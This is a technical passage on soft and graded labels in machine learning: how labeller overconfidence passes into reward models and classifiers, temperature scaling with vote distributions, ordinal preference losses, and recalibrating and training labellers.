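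For the Georgia prompt, suppose "Tbilisi" scores 3 points more than "Atlanta" if the user means the country and 3 points less if they mean the state. If there is a 60% chance they mean the country, the average difference is 0.6. A model that judges the answers perfectly in both contexts but puts that chance at 80% would predict 1.8. The entire error of 1.2 comes from misjudging how likely each meaning is, so better labels on the two answers would not reduce it.

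This separates a split from a mild preference, because the preferred response changes with the context only when there is a split. It works only if the reward model uses the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which each context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. Existing models did better with added context but sometimes did not fully use it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such examples was better at judging responses in context than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

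GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and the researchers deliberately made the right choice fairly easy once the context was known. Real contexts are often harder to state and to apply. Pitis and colleagues found that a model could infer a useful user profile from 16 to 32 of that user's earlier preferences. Such a profile could show that someone likes short answers, but it would seldom show whether they mean the country or the state when they ask about Georgia.

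## What models learn from graded labels

A reward model learns the average share of credits for each pair of responses. Any model trained on graded labels with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, also learns their average. Averaging removes some errors in labellers' credits but keeps others.

### Why the model learns the average label

Suppose M labellers judge the same input. Labeller m gives option k the share $p_k^{(m)}$, and the model gives it the probability $q_k$. The average loss over the labellers is

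$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\ln q_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k \bar p_k\ln \bar p_k}_{\text{depends only on the labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \bar p_k\ln\frac{\bar p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{distance from the average label}}$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the average label $\bar p$ and positive otherwise. Training therefore moves the model towards the average label, even if no single labeller gave it. Inputs rarely repeat exactly, so the average also includes labels for inputs that the model treats as alike.

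Hard labels can lead to the same result. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that a hard label drawn at random in proportion to the shares has the same expected loss as the shares. With a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the developer could use the first option as the label in 70% of training passes and the second in 30%. This would make each step noisier without changing the target.

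To see which errors survive, write a labeller's share as

$$p_k^{(m)} = \pi_k + b_k + e_k^{(m)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share the developer wants, $b_k$ is a bias that all labellers have in common, and $e_k^{(m)}$ is an individual error that averages zero. With more labellers, the individual errors cancel and the average label approaches $\pi_k + b_k$. The model then copies the bias.

Suppose all labellers are overconfident in the same way, so that the odds they state are the true odds raised to the power 1.5.

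| True probability | True odds | Stated odds | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 82.8 | 0.99 |

A true probability of 0.80 becomes a label of 0.89, and a thousand such labellers would still average 0.89. Hard labels could be even worse, because if every labeller thinks the same option is likelier and picks it, the average label is 1.00. But if the developer can find out which option was correct, hard labels based on those outcomes average 0.80.

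In a reward model, this overconfidence multiplies every score difference by 1.5. At a true share of 0.80, the difference is ln 8 = 2.08 instead of ln 4 = 1.39. The order of the responses stays the same, but the next stage of training pushes the language model more strongly towards the higher-scoring response. If two responses start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.5, the trained model gives the better one 98% of the time instead of 94%. Raising β by 50% would undo this only if the power is 1.5 on every kind of prompt, which the hard–easy effect makes unlikely.

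Individual errors also don't cancel completely if they are symmetrical in the odds rather than in the shares. If the true odds are 4 to 1 and one labeller doubles them while another halves them, they state shares of 0.89 and 0.67, which average 0.78 instead of 0.80.

### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

When a developer collects several new labels per item, the labels become soft and some of the old answers turn out to be wrong. Studies that compare the new soft labels with the old hard ones therefore can't show whether the softness or the corrections helped.

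Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They used about 5,500 images of digits, chosen to include easy, ambiguous and hard cases. Some were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. A neural network made the others by blending two digits, and the soft labels for these synthetic digits came from another model's probabilities.

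The researchers recruited 480 people in France, Germany and the United States, who each judged about 70 images. Labellers answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9 on each image. The researchers chose this format because people are poor at stating numerical probabilities and often stop at the first plausible option when they can tick several. They excluded anyone who misread one of three clear digits. Each image received about six labels on average.

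The researchers made each soft label by counting "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, rescaling each person's answers to sum to one, and averaging over people. Someone who answered "yes" to the label 7 and "unsure" to the label 1 therefore contributed 0.67 to 7 and 0.33 to 1. The researchers chose the value of 0.5 and no labeller stated a number, so these are not credit allocations. Counting "unsure" as 1 gave similar results.

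The majority label changed for about 3% of the real digits and 33% of the synthetic ones. All labellers agreed on 60% of the real digits but only 19% of the synthetic ones.

The control was a third set of labels, which gave each image only the new majority answer as a hard label. Training on the control labels instead of the original ones measures the benefit of correcting answers, and training on the soft labels instead of the control labels measures the benefit of softness. The table gives the change in accuracy (agreement with the new majority answer) in percentage points, as a range over three small neural networks.

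| Test images | Correcting the answers | Making the labels soft |
|---|---|---|
| Real digits, labellers agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Real digits, labellers disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic digits, labellers agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic digits, labellers disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the answers mattered most for synthetic digits that people found clear, where the old labels had often been wrong. The gains from soft labels on real digits were mostly small compared with the variation between training runs.

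Calibration improved more. The next table shows how far the predictions of LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, were from people's soft labels on images where labellers disagreed. Lower is better in every column.

| Training labels | Real digits, divergence | Real digits, Brier score | Synthetic digits, divergence | Synthetic digits, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.214 | 0.290 | 1.612 | 0.334 |
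| New majority | 1.661 | 0.281 | 0.905 | 0.237 |
| Soft | 0.669 | 0.189 | 0.479 | 0.157 |

Most of the improvement on real digits came from using soft labels, while more than half of the improvement on synthetic digits came from correcting the answers. The original synthetic labels were already soft, but models trained on them did worse than models trained on hard labels from people, because the synthetic labels often favoured the wrong digit. The models learned the average synthetic label well, including its bias, so their accuracy on disputed images was 77% to 88% when tested against the synthetic labels but only 54% to 56% against people's majority answers.

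Models trained on people's soft labels were also less confident on the images that made people unsure. For one network, the rank correlation on synthetic digits between the model's confidence and the share of unsure labellers was −0.72 after training on soft labels, −0.38 with the new majority labels and −0.10 with the original labels.

The test favours soft labels somewhat, because the training and test labels came from the same procedure. Six labels per image were enough for these gains, but the networks were small and the synthetic test set had only 373 images. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for natural photographs, medical images or language.

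The CIFAR-10S experiment leaves open whether labels that reflect people's doubt help more than softening every label by the same amount. Giving every class an equal share reduced calibration error as much as using people's answers did, but Collins and colleagues softened only 900 of the 7,000 training labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10H and used people's vote shares for all of them. Calibration error was 0.019 with vote shares, 0.060 with label smoothing and 0.070 with majority labels. Cross-entropy against the votes was 0.510, 0.626 and 0.728, respectively. Information about which images are doubtful therefore seems to matter when the whole training set is softened.

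### Why majority votes give the wrong correction

Developers often adjust a trained model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T. A T above 1 lowers confidence. They choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled items, so the result again depends on the average label.

Suppose people split 70–30 between two options, and the model's raw scores for them differ by 2, which gives the favourite a probability of 88%. If the developer uses only the majority vote, the label is 100% for the favourite, and lowering T always reduces the loss on this item because it raises the model's confidence. If the developer uses the full split, the loss is lowest at 70% confidence, which requires T ≈ 2.4.

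Tao and colleagues prove that majority votes lead to a lower T than the full split of votes whenever the model's confidence on the ambiguous items is higher than the level of agreement among people. They tested the effect on photographs from CIFAR-10H and sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. The table shows ECE, in per cent, against labels drawn at random from people's votes.

| Adjustment and the labels used to fit it | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
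|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 27.79 |
| Temperature, majority votes | 4.29 | 10.55 |
| Temperature, all votes | 1.51 | 3.22 |
| Temperature, one random vote per item | 1.45 | 2.82 |
| Temperature, majority votes softened evenly | 1.57 | 4.16 |
| Flexible adjustment, majority votes | 4.46 | 11.55 |
| Flexible adjustment, all votes | 1.25 | 2.57 |

The flexible adjustment can change how each option's score affects the others. With majority votes, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the problem was the labels, not the simplicity of temperature scaling. With all votes, its error was 55% to 87% lower than that of temperature scaling with majority votes, across eight combinations of dataset and model. Four combinations used simulated dermatologists, and on the four with human votes the reduction was 71% to 84%.

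One random vote per item worked about as well as all the votes. This follows from the average-label result, because the expected value of a random vote is the item's average label, and the noise largely cancels when one constant is estimated from thousands of items.

Even the majority votes worked fairly well once softened. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave, on average, to answers other than the majority one, and spread that amount evenly over all the options. This method needs no record of disagreement, but it depends on the model's uncertainty being a good estimate of people's. On one set of skin images, it reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while using the full distribution reduced it to 7.1%.

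Credits could systematically overstate how much the crowd agrees, whereas the votes used in these experiments could do so only by chance. If labellers raised the true odds to the power 1.5, and the model's scores were otherwise right, the fitted T would be too low by a factor of 1.5. For the photographs, it would fall from 3.18 to 2.12, almost as low as the 2.03 that majority votes gave.

### When graded preferences are better than choices

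Many developers collect graded preferences and then discard the grades. For Llama 3, Meta's labellers rated how much better the preferred response was on a four-level scale. Meta then merged the top two levels and dropped the pairs rated at the other two, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

Liu and colleagues propose turning each level into a number Z from 0 to 1 and using it as a soft label in the Bradley–Terry loss. Let π be the share of the population that prefers response A. Their one assumption is that labels are right on average for every pair:

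$$E[Z \mid \text{prompt and responses}] = \pi$$

The calibration assumption is that the labels for each pair average to the share of people who prefer A. If 75% of people prefer A, the labels must average 0.75, but each labeller's number need not be 0.75. Ordinary choices between A and B satisfy this assumption because 75% of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, even though a single 1 would be badly overconfident as a probability.

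Because the loss is linear in the label, all scales that satisfy the assumption have the same expected loss, but some give noisier labels than others. If π is 0.80, single choices have a variance of 0.16. If labellers can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, then 60% wins and 40% ties average 0.80 with a variance of 0.06. If the scale has a level at 0.80 and everyone uses it, the variance is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that labels on any scale satisfying the assumption make a model no more prone to fitting noise than single choices do.

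They tested this by training two small language models as reward models. The table shows accuracy on a separate benchmark.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On new pairs from the training dataset, the scales differed by about half a point at most.

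A larger reward model, not people, supplied the "true" shares, and the researchers rounded them at random to produce labels that satisfied the assumption exactly. The experiment therefore shows how useful graded labels are if they are unbiased, but it doesn't test whether people's labels are unbiased.

There are good reasons to doubt that graded labels are calibrated. Labellers may overstate the odds, or they may report how strongly they prefer a response rather than how likely people are to prefer it. If everyone slightly prefers A and "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the labels average 0.75 although the whole population prefers A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. That makes the label a forecast of other people's choices, so its accuracy depends on how well labellers know the population.

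### Using the label as a weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses graded preferences differently, in methods that train a language model without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let h measure how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, on a logarithmic scale, and let p be the soft label for the preferred response, at least 0.5. Three possible losses are

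$$\underbrace{-\ln\sigma(h)}_{\text{DPO}} \qquad \underbrace{-p\ln\sigma(h)-(1-p)\ln(1-\sigma(h))}_{\text{conservative DPO}} \qquad \underbrace{-\ln\sigma\bigl((2p-1)h\bigr)}_{\text{geometric DPO}}$$

DPO does not use the soft label p. Conservative DPO uses cross-entropy with p as the target, so its loss is lowest where σ(h) = p, where h is the implicit reward margin. Geometric DPO multiplies h by 2p − 1, a factor of 0.9 for a label of 0.95, 0.1 for a label of 0.55 and zero for an even split.

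When training starts, h is zero, and the conservative and geometric losses have the same slope, 0.5 − p. With a label of 0.80, the conservative loss falls until h reaches 1.39, where the model's implied preference matches the label, while the geometric loss keeps falling as h grows. With the geometric loss, the label still affects how strongly a pair influences training, but the model doesn't learn it as a probability.

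In the experiments, small language models learned to write summaries, helpful and harmless replies, and everyday plans. The table shows how often a judge preferred their responses to those of PaLM 2-L, a larger model from Google.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
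| Geometric DPO | **19.3%** | **88.9%** | **77.7%** | **85.5%** |

Conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which response in a new pair had the higher label, but it usually produced the worst responses. The researchers explain that reproducing people's preferences accurately is a different goal from writing the best single response. A model can match every label even if its most probable output is a mediocre response of a kind that was common in the training data.

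The researchers simulated the soft labels with PaLM 2-L, using the probability it gave to each response being better, and used the same model to judge the results. They left human labels to future work. Their comparison shows that the choice of loss affects how this judge rates the results, but it can't show how the method handles errors in human labels.

If labellers gave 0.89 where the correct label was 0.80, the target h in conservative DPO would be 2.08 instead of 1.39, and the pair's weight in geometric DPO would rise from 0.60 to 0.78. On a prompt that splits people 60–40, the geometric weight is only 0.2, which limits the influence of the split. But the weight is equally low when everyone mildly prefers one response. In both cases, the loss still pushes the model towards the majority's choice without limit.

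### Graded labels or more hard labels

A fair comparison gives both kinds of label the same budget. How much longer a graded label takes depends on how long labellers need to examine the item. CIFAR-10S answers took about 18 times as long as single choices, because people can recognise most photographs at a glance. With long texts, labellers spend most of their time reading. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), five labellers gave over 25,000 answers stating how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another. They reported informally that this took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better response.

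How much a shared bias matters depends on the number of labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A and a developer wants to estimate that share. If M labellers each make a single choice, the expected squared error is 0.16/M. Suppose M other labellers instead allocate credits to forecast the share. They all overstate the odds, raising them to the power 1.5, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 credits. The expected squared error of their average is 0.0079 + 0.0225/M, where 0.0079 comes from the shared bias.

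| Labelling task | Same labelling time | Error with credits | Error with choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1 allocation or 18 choices | 0.030 | **0.009** |
| Long texts | 10 allocations or 11 choices | **0.010** | 0.015 |
| Long texts | 20 allocations or 22 choices | 0.009 | **0.007** |

Choices are better from the start for photographs, but for long texts credits are better up to about 15 allocations, after which their bias outweighs the noise in the choices. Without that bias, credits would remain better. Even with one label per item, a large dataset can reach the point where choices become better, because a model combines evidence from many similar items.

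*Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, a 2025 paper on cheaper ways to build soft labels, notes that people often struggle to assign accurate probabilities, so a developer may still need several labellers per item.

Developers can also get more out of hard labels by not combining them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph and trained models either on the vote shares or on one vote at a time, with a different vote in each pass. Individual votes gave lower cross-entropy at each of these sizes, for example 0.565 against 0.586 with five votes. Both methods did much better than training on the majority of all the votes, roughly 51 per photograph, which gave 0.728. The small advantage of individual votes is uncertain because each setting had only five training runs, and the two methods performed about equally when the models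 had all the votes. Spreading the votes over more items may help further, as it did for Li and colleagues' judge models.

The 2026 experiments described here train classifiers on digits and photographs, or adjust classifiers of sentence pairs that were already trained. They don't test whether people's credits improve the training of a language model that writes responses. Whitfill and Slocum's experiments come closer to testing this, but their labels measure the value of an improvement rather than a probability. Whitfill and Slocum argue that choices can't show how much an improvement matters. Votes would be almost unanimous for a response without a spelling mistake, and also for one without dangerous medical advice. Credits that express a probability have the same limitation, because the better response would get nearly 100 in both comparisons.

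Whitfill and Slocum trained models so that the score difference between two responses matched the amount the labeller stated, after rescaling each labeller's amounts. They used squared error, which is also lowest at the average label. In a small test, labellers compared two hypothetical models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model the labellers preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%.

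They also report that graded labels would work better than choices even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many. That estimate comes from simulated labels, which a reward model produced without human error or bias. With people's labels, the advantage was less clear. A model trained on amounts favoured the better response in 51.6% of new pairs, against 51.1% for one trained on choices, so neither did much better than chance. Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, training on amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7% for choices.

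## Correcting labels and repairing prompts

A developer can adjust credits after collecting them, or change the task so that the credits are easier to interpret. Adjustment can correct errors that follow a pattern, such as a labeller always overstating the odds, but it can't recover information the labeller never recorded, such as which Georgia they had in mind.

### Recalibration from gold items

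Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the accuracy that the labeller has achieved at that level of confidence. The developer mixes gold items into the work and compares the credits on them with the trusted answers. Few labellers give enough gold answers at each level for a separate correction, so developers can instead fit a straight line between stated and observed log-odds. If p is the stated probability and p\* the corrected one, the line is

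$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A slope b below 1 means the labeller's numbers are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept a corrects a constant bias, such as saying "yes" too readily. Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that make the labeller's record of right and wrong answers most probable.

For example, a labeller choosing between two options might be right on only 75% of the answers they give with 90% confidence. The stated odds are 9 to 1 and the observed odds are 3 to 1. If the line leaves 50% unchanged, so that a is zero, the slope is ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5. To correct a stated 80%, the developer halves its log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1, or 67%.

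With more than two options, the developer can raise every share to the power b and rescale the results to sum to 100. This is temperature scaling with T = 1/b. With a slope b of 0.5, the Danube allocation of 70, 20, 10 and 0 becomes 52, 28, 20 and 0. Hungary stays at 0 even if the labeller's zeros are often wrong.

Entries of 0 and 100 also have infinite log-odds, so the developer has to replace them before fitting the line, and the corrected value depends on the replacement. At a slope of 0.5, an entry of 100 on a two-option question becomes 97% if the developer first changes it to 99.9, but 91% if they change it to 99.

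A slope based on few gold items is unreliable, so it makes sense to pull it towards the average slope of the group:

$$b_{\text{used}} = w\,b_{\text{labeller}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{group}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across labellers, and s is the standard error of this labeller's slope. The table uses assumed values of 0.8 for the group average and 0.2 for τ. The labeller answers every gold item with 90% confidence and gets three quarters of them right.

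| Gold answers | Weight on the labeller's own slope | Slope used | A stated 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 67% |

*LOUC* (2023), a study of people who match data records, suggests adjusting confidence according to the type of labeller. A developer could use one average for specialists and another for crowd workers, instead of a single average for everyone.

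The correction helps whether the slope is low because of real overconfidence or because of random error in the numbers. But it can't distinguish between answers that the labeller gave the same credits, and it applies only to work similar to the gold items.

### Screening out ambiguous gold items

Ambiguous gold items hide overconfidence when the key always lists the likelier reading, because a correct hedge then looks like underconfidence. The table shows the same labeller's slope if they also put 80 credits on the likelier answer to each ambiguous question.

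| Ambiguous share of the gold answers | Accuracy at 80 credits | Fitted slope | 90 credits become |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.50 | 75 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.73 | 83 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.16 | 93 |

The right figure for clear questions is 75. When half the gold items are ambiguous, the correction makes an overconfident labeller more extreme.

The developer has to remove these items before fitting, because the record of right and wrong answers doesn't show which ones were ambiguous. One way is to ask a few careful people to list every answer they could defend and the reading behind it, then drop any item with more than one answer. Dropping every item that people disagree on would be a mistake, because hard questions also cause disagreement, and without them the gold set would show only how labellers perform on easy ones.

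### Using agreement when there is no key

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* describes a correction that uses other labellers' answers in place of a key. The first step converts a confidence c in one of C options into

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)(C-1)}.$$

With four options, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. With ten options, it becomes 50%.

The second step multiplies the odds by A/D. Among the shared items where somebody gives a particular label, A is the fraction where both the labeller and at least one colleague give it. D is how often the labeller gives that label when their colleagues don't. If A is 0.8 and D is 0.1, a probability of 75% rises to 96%. If A is 0.5 and D is 0.25, it rises only to 86%. When there are fewer than three relevant items, the method uses the labeller's confidence instead.

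The researchers trained classifiers on the corrected labels, with mixed results. On tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, which had four possible labels, the correction raised F1 from 74.5 to 75.2 and lowered ECE from 0.106 to 0.099. On reports debunking COVID-19 disinformation, which had ten possible labels, F1 fell from 71.1 to 70.4 and ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.118. The researchers attribute the worse result to the larger number of labels and confidence levels, combined with too few items that several people had labelled. Results also varied a lot between test splits, so the gain on the tweets could be noise. Both test sets contained mainly items on which confident labellers agreed, which makes the answer key more reliable but leaves performance on ambiguous items mostly untested.

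The method is circular if labellers share a mistake. If most of them haven't thought of the US state of Georgia, those who answer "Tbilisi" confirm one another, and their confidence rises. Someone who notices both readings and answers "Atlanta" gets less credit. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails when poor labellers agree. A model trained on the labels would then learn the shared bias.

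Weighting labels by people's uncorrected confidence could give the least skilled labellers too much influence. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews several studies that found labellers' confidence usually reliable, but warns that unskilled people tend to overrate themselves.

### Pooling several people's probabilities

Even if every labeller is calibrated, the average of their labels may not be. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged probability forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

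Random error is lopsided near the ends of the scale. A label that should be 99% can be at most one point too high but many points too low, which pulls the average down. The median of a large group's labels avoids this problem.

Missing information affects the median as well. Someone with one piece of evidence may sensibly stop at 60%, knowing that other evidence could point the other way. But if five people start from even odds and each reach 60% from independent evidence, their median is 60%, while their combined evidence supports a probability of about 88% (odds of 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6 to 1). If all five relied on the same evidence, 60% is still the right answer.

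Baron and colleagues correct for both effects with

$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a},$$

which is the recalibration line with slope a and no intercept. They fitted it to forecasts of 80 two-option questions about international events, from a study with almost 2,000 forecasters in its first year. The forecasters rated their own expertise on each question.

| Forecasts combined | Best a | An average or median of 70% becomes | Brier score before | Brier score after |
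|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 89% | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 82% | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 93% | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 88% | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert forecasters' averages needed a larger adjustment toward 0% or 100%, as the theory predicts if each forecaster had less of the available information. But the results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose and scored each constant on the same questions, after removing a near miss and a misleading question on which the average forecast had been wrong. The adjustment does harm in such cases because, as *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* points out, making an average more extreme can worsen calibration if it starts on the wrong side of 50%. With *a* at 2.43, an average of 40%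 for the correct option would fall to 27%.

Baron and colleagues also expect the average to need a weaker push towards certainty when a question has irreducible uncertainty, which no available information could remove. Many ambiguous prompts are like this. If every labeller thinks there is a 70% chance that the writer meant the country Georgia, their average should stay at 70%, because they are all judging from the same few words. A developer who wants to know how a crowd would divide has even less reason to push the average towards certainty.

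Individual overconfidence requires the opposite correction, and Baron and colleagues have found groups whose averages had to be made less extreme. The developer therefore has to pool the labels and then estimate the constant from gold items for the specific task, instead of using a constant from forecasting.

Similar problems arise when labellers make single choices. The majority vote was underconfident across the 39 human datasets that Singer and colleagues studied, but methods that model the labellers were overconfident. The classic example is Dawid–Skene, which estimates each labeller's error rates and uses them to combine the votes. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions and split 4–1, the vote share is 80%. A model with these error rates gives the majority answer odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. That is correct if the labellers make mistakes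 independently, but too high if a confusing prompt misled several of them at once.

Singer and colleagues tried temperature scaling, fitted on items with known answers, both alone and after averaging each method's probabilities with those of the majority vote and Dawid–Skene. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points. GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty, and CrowdFM is a neural network trained on artificial labelling data.

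| Method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.98 | 10.64 | **8.48** |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.58 | **5.88** | 7.17 |
| GLAD | 13.69 | **6.06** | 6.27 |
| CrowdFM | 12.50 | **4.26** | 4.62 |

Scaling alone did little for the majority vote, probably because it uses only the vote shares. Seven votes out of ten and 70 out of 100 get the same corrected probability, though the larger crowd provides much stronger evidence. Dawid–Skene also uses the number of votes, so averaging adds some of that information. For the three model-based methods, scaling alone worked better. The averaging method has no guarantee, and both corrections need gold items.

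*Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) had earlier combined soft labels from several such methods to train language classifiers. No single method was best on all four tasks, but the combinations gave the most consistent calibration on data from new sources.

### Feedback and training

Labellers can also learn to give better-calibrated probabilities if they get feedback on their calibration. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback helped, and all of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Telling people only the outcomes had very little effect. A developer who shows labellers the right answer after each gold item may therefore achieve little without also showing them how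 often they are right when they say 90%.

The training can be short. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, saw the same early improvement when they cut their programme from 11 sessions to three. One session of 200 questions would take almost two hours if each question took 32 seconds, the time CIFAR-10S labellers needed per photograph.

Feedback can also lower confidence that is already too low. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an early experiment in which people learned how they had done on five general-knowledge questions, getting about half right. They were less overconfident on the next 30 than people who received no feedback. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, however, feedback did not improve the overall calibration of 69 doctors in training. On cases they diagnosed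 correctly, those who received feedback were more underconfident than those who did not, with a bias of −0.35 compared with −0.25 on a scale where zero is perfect. On cases they got wrong, both groups were about equally overconfident.

Practice alone may explain some of the gains reported for training. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, average underconfidence fell from 14.5 to 6.3 points over the experiment, and it fell significantly even among people who got no feedback. The size of the change differed between people who got feedback and people who didn't.

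*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared giving people calibration feedback, asking them to think about the opposite answer, and asking them to think in terms of bets. All three improved accuracy, but only the first two improved ECE. Feedback took extra time, and people disliked thinking about the opposite answer. Participants who had none of these aids were the worst calibrated, yet they judged their confidence more appropriate than the feedback and opposite-answer groups did. Asking labellers whether they feel well calibrated therefore can't replace testing their calibration.

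Studies differ on whether training on one task improves calibration on others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw no benefit on two of their other tasks, while *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* found that eight sessions of feedback on a visual task also improved people's confidence judgements in a memory task. The safest course is to train labellers on the task they will do and test them again afterwards. The developer must then refit any recalibration line. If the labeller with a slope of 0.5 learns to give accurate judgements of 80%, the old line would still reduce them to 67%.

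### Asking labellers about the prompt

Neither training nor recalibration tells a developer why someone split their credits. Separate response options can, if the labeller has noticed the problem.

| Response | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Credits only | Where does the Danube rise? | Treat the shares as doubt about the fact and recalibrate them |
| "Several answers are acceptable" | Name a prime below 10 | Record every acceptable answer instead of dividing one total between them |
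| "The prompt is unclear" | What is the capital of Georgia? | Ask which readings are possible and collect credits under each |

The last two need separate buttons, because a single "problem with this question" button would group the question about primes with the one about Georgia, and only the Georgia question needs clarification.

A second-choice label doesn't provide this information either. It can mean that the item is hard to judge, or that both labels fit. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* collected 569 optional second labels for vaccine tweets where the first labeller had been unsure. Adding these labels raised F1 from 73.7 to 74.5 when confidence was also used, but lowered it from 71.0 to 70.7 when it wasn't.

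Asking labellers which reading they assumed also makes recalibration safer. The labeller in the Georgia example gave a 70% chance that the question meant the country, and was fairly sure of both capitals. If this person's factual judgements have a slope of 0.5, the developer can correct them without changing the 70–30 judgement about what the question meant.

| | Tbilisi | Batumi | Atlanta | Savannah | Chance of the country reading |
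|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original credits | 63 | 7 | 24 | 6 | 70% |
| Correcting the whole allocation | 44 | 15 | 27 | 14 | 59% |
| Correcting only the answers within each reading | 52.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 10 | 70% |

Correcting the whole allocation changes what the labeller believes about the writer's meaning, which the gold items never tested.

These questions take time, and an "unclear" button lets labelers skip items that are merely difficult. To discourage this, the developer can include some clear gold items and count "unclear" as a wrong answer on them. Listing possible readings helps people who would have missed one, but may lead them to accept too many. In *AmbiEnt*, crowd workers accepted nearly half the decoys.

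### Matching the remedy to the cause

Once the developer knows an item causes problems, they can add context or clarify the instructions. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether measuring the cause of the problem first helps to choose between these remedies. Workers rated how closely two words were related, or how toxic an online comment was, by marking a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point.

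Wide ranges indicate ambiguity, and ranges that overlap less than expected by chance indicate disagreement. Suppose one person marks 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and another marks 3 to 6. Their average width is 2.5, and the second range covers half of the first, more than the 30% expected if it were placed at random. If the second person marks 6 to 9 instead, the average width is still 2.5, but the ranges don't overlap.

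For each task, Chen and Zhang collected ratings of 50 items under three conditions, with 25 different workers in each. The first group saw only the items. The second also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the message a comment replied to. The third received extra guidelines, written by other people who had discussed their disagreements in a live chat. The table shows the changes on the 10% of items most affected by each problem.

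| Problem and remedy | Word pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous items, with context: change in ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Most disputed items, with guidelines: change in disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |

Each of these figures comes from only five items, which the researchers picked for having the worst initial scores. Scores based on about five ratings per item are noisy, so some of the improvement would have happened without any remedy. The comparison between remedies is better evidence, since the mismatched remedy did not produce a significant reduction in either case.

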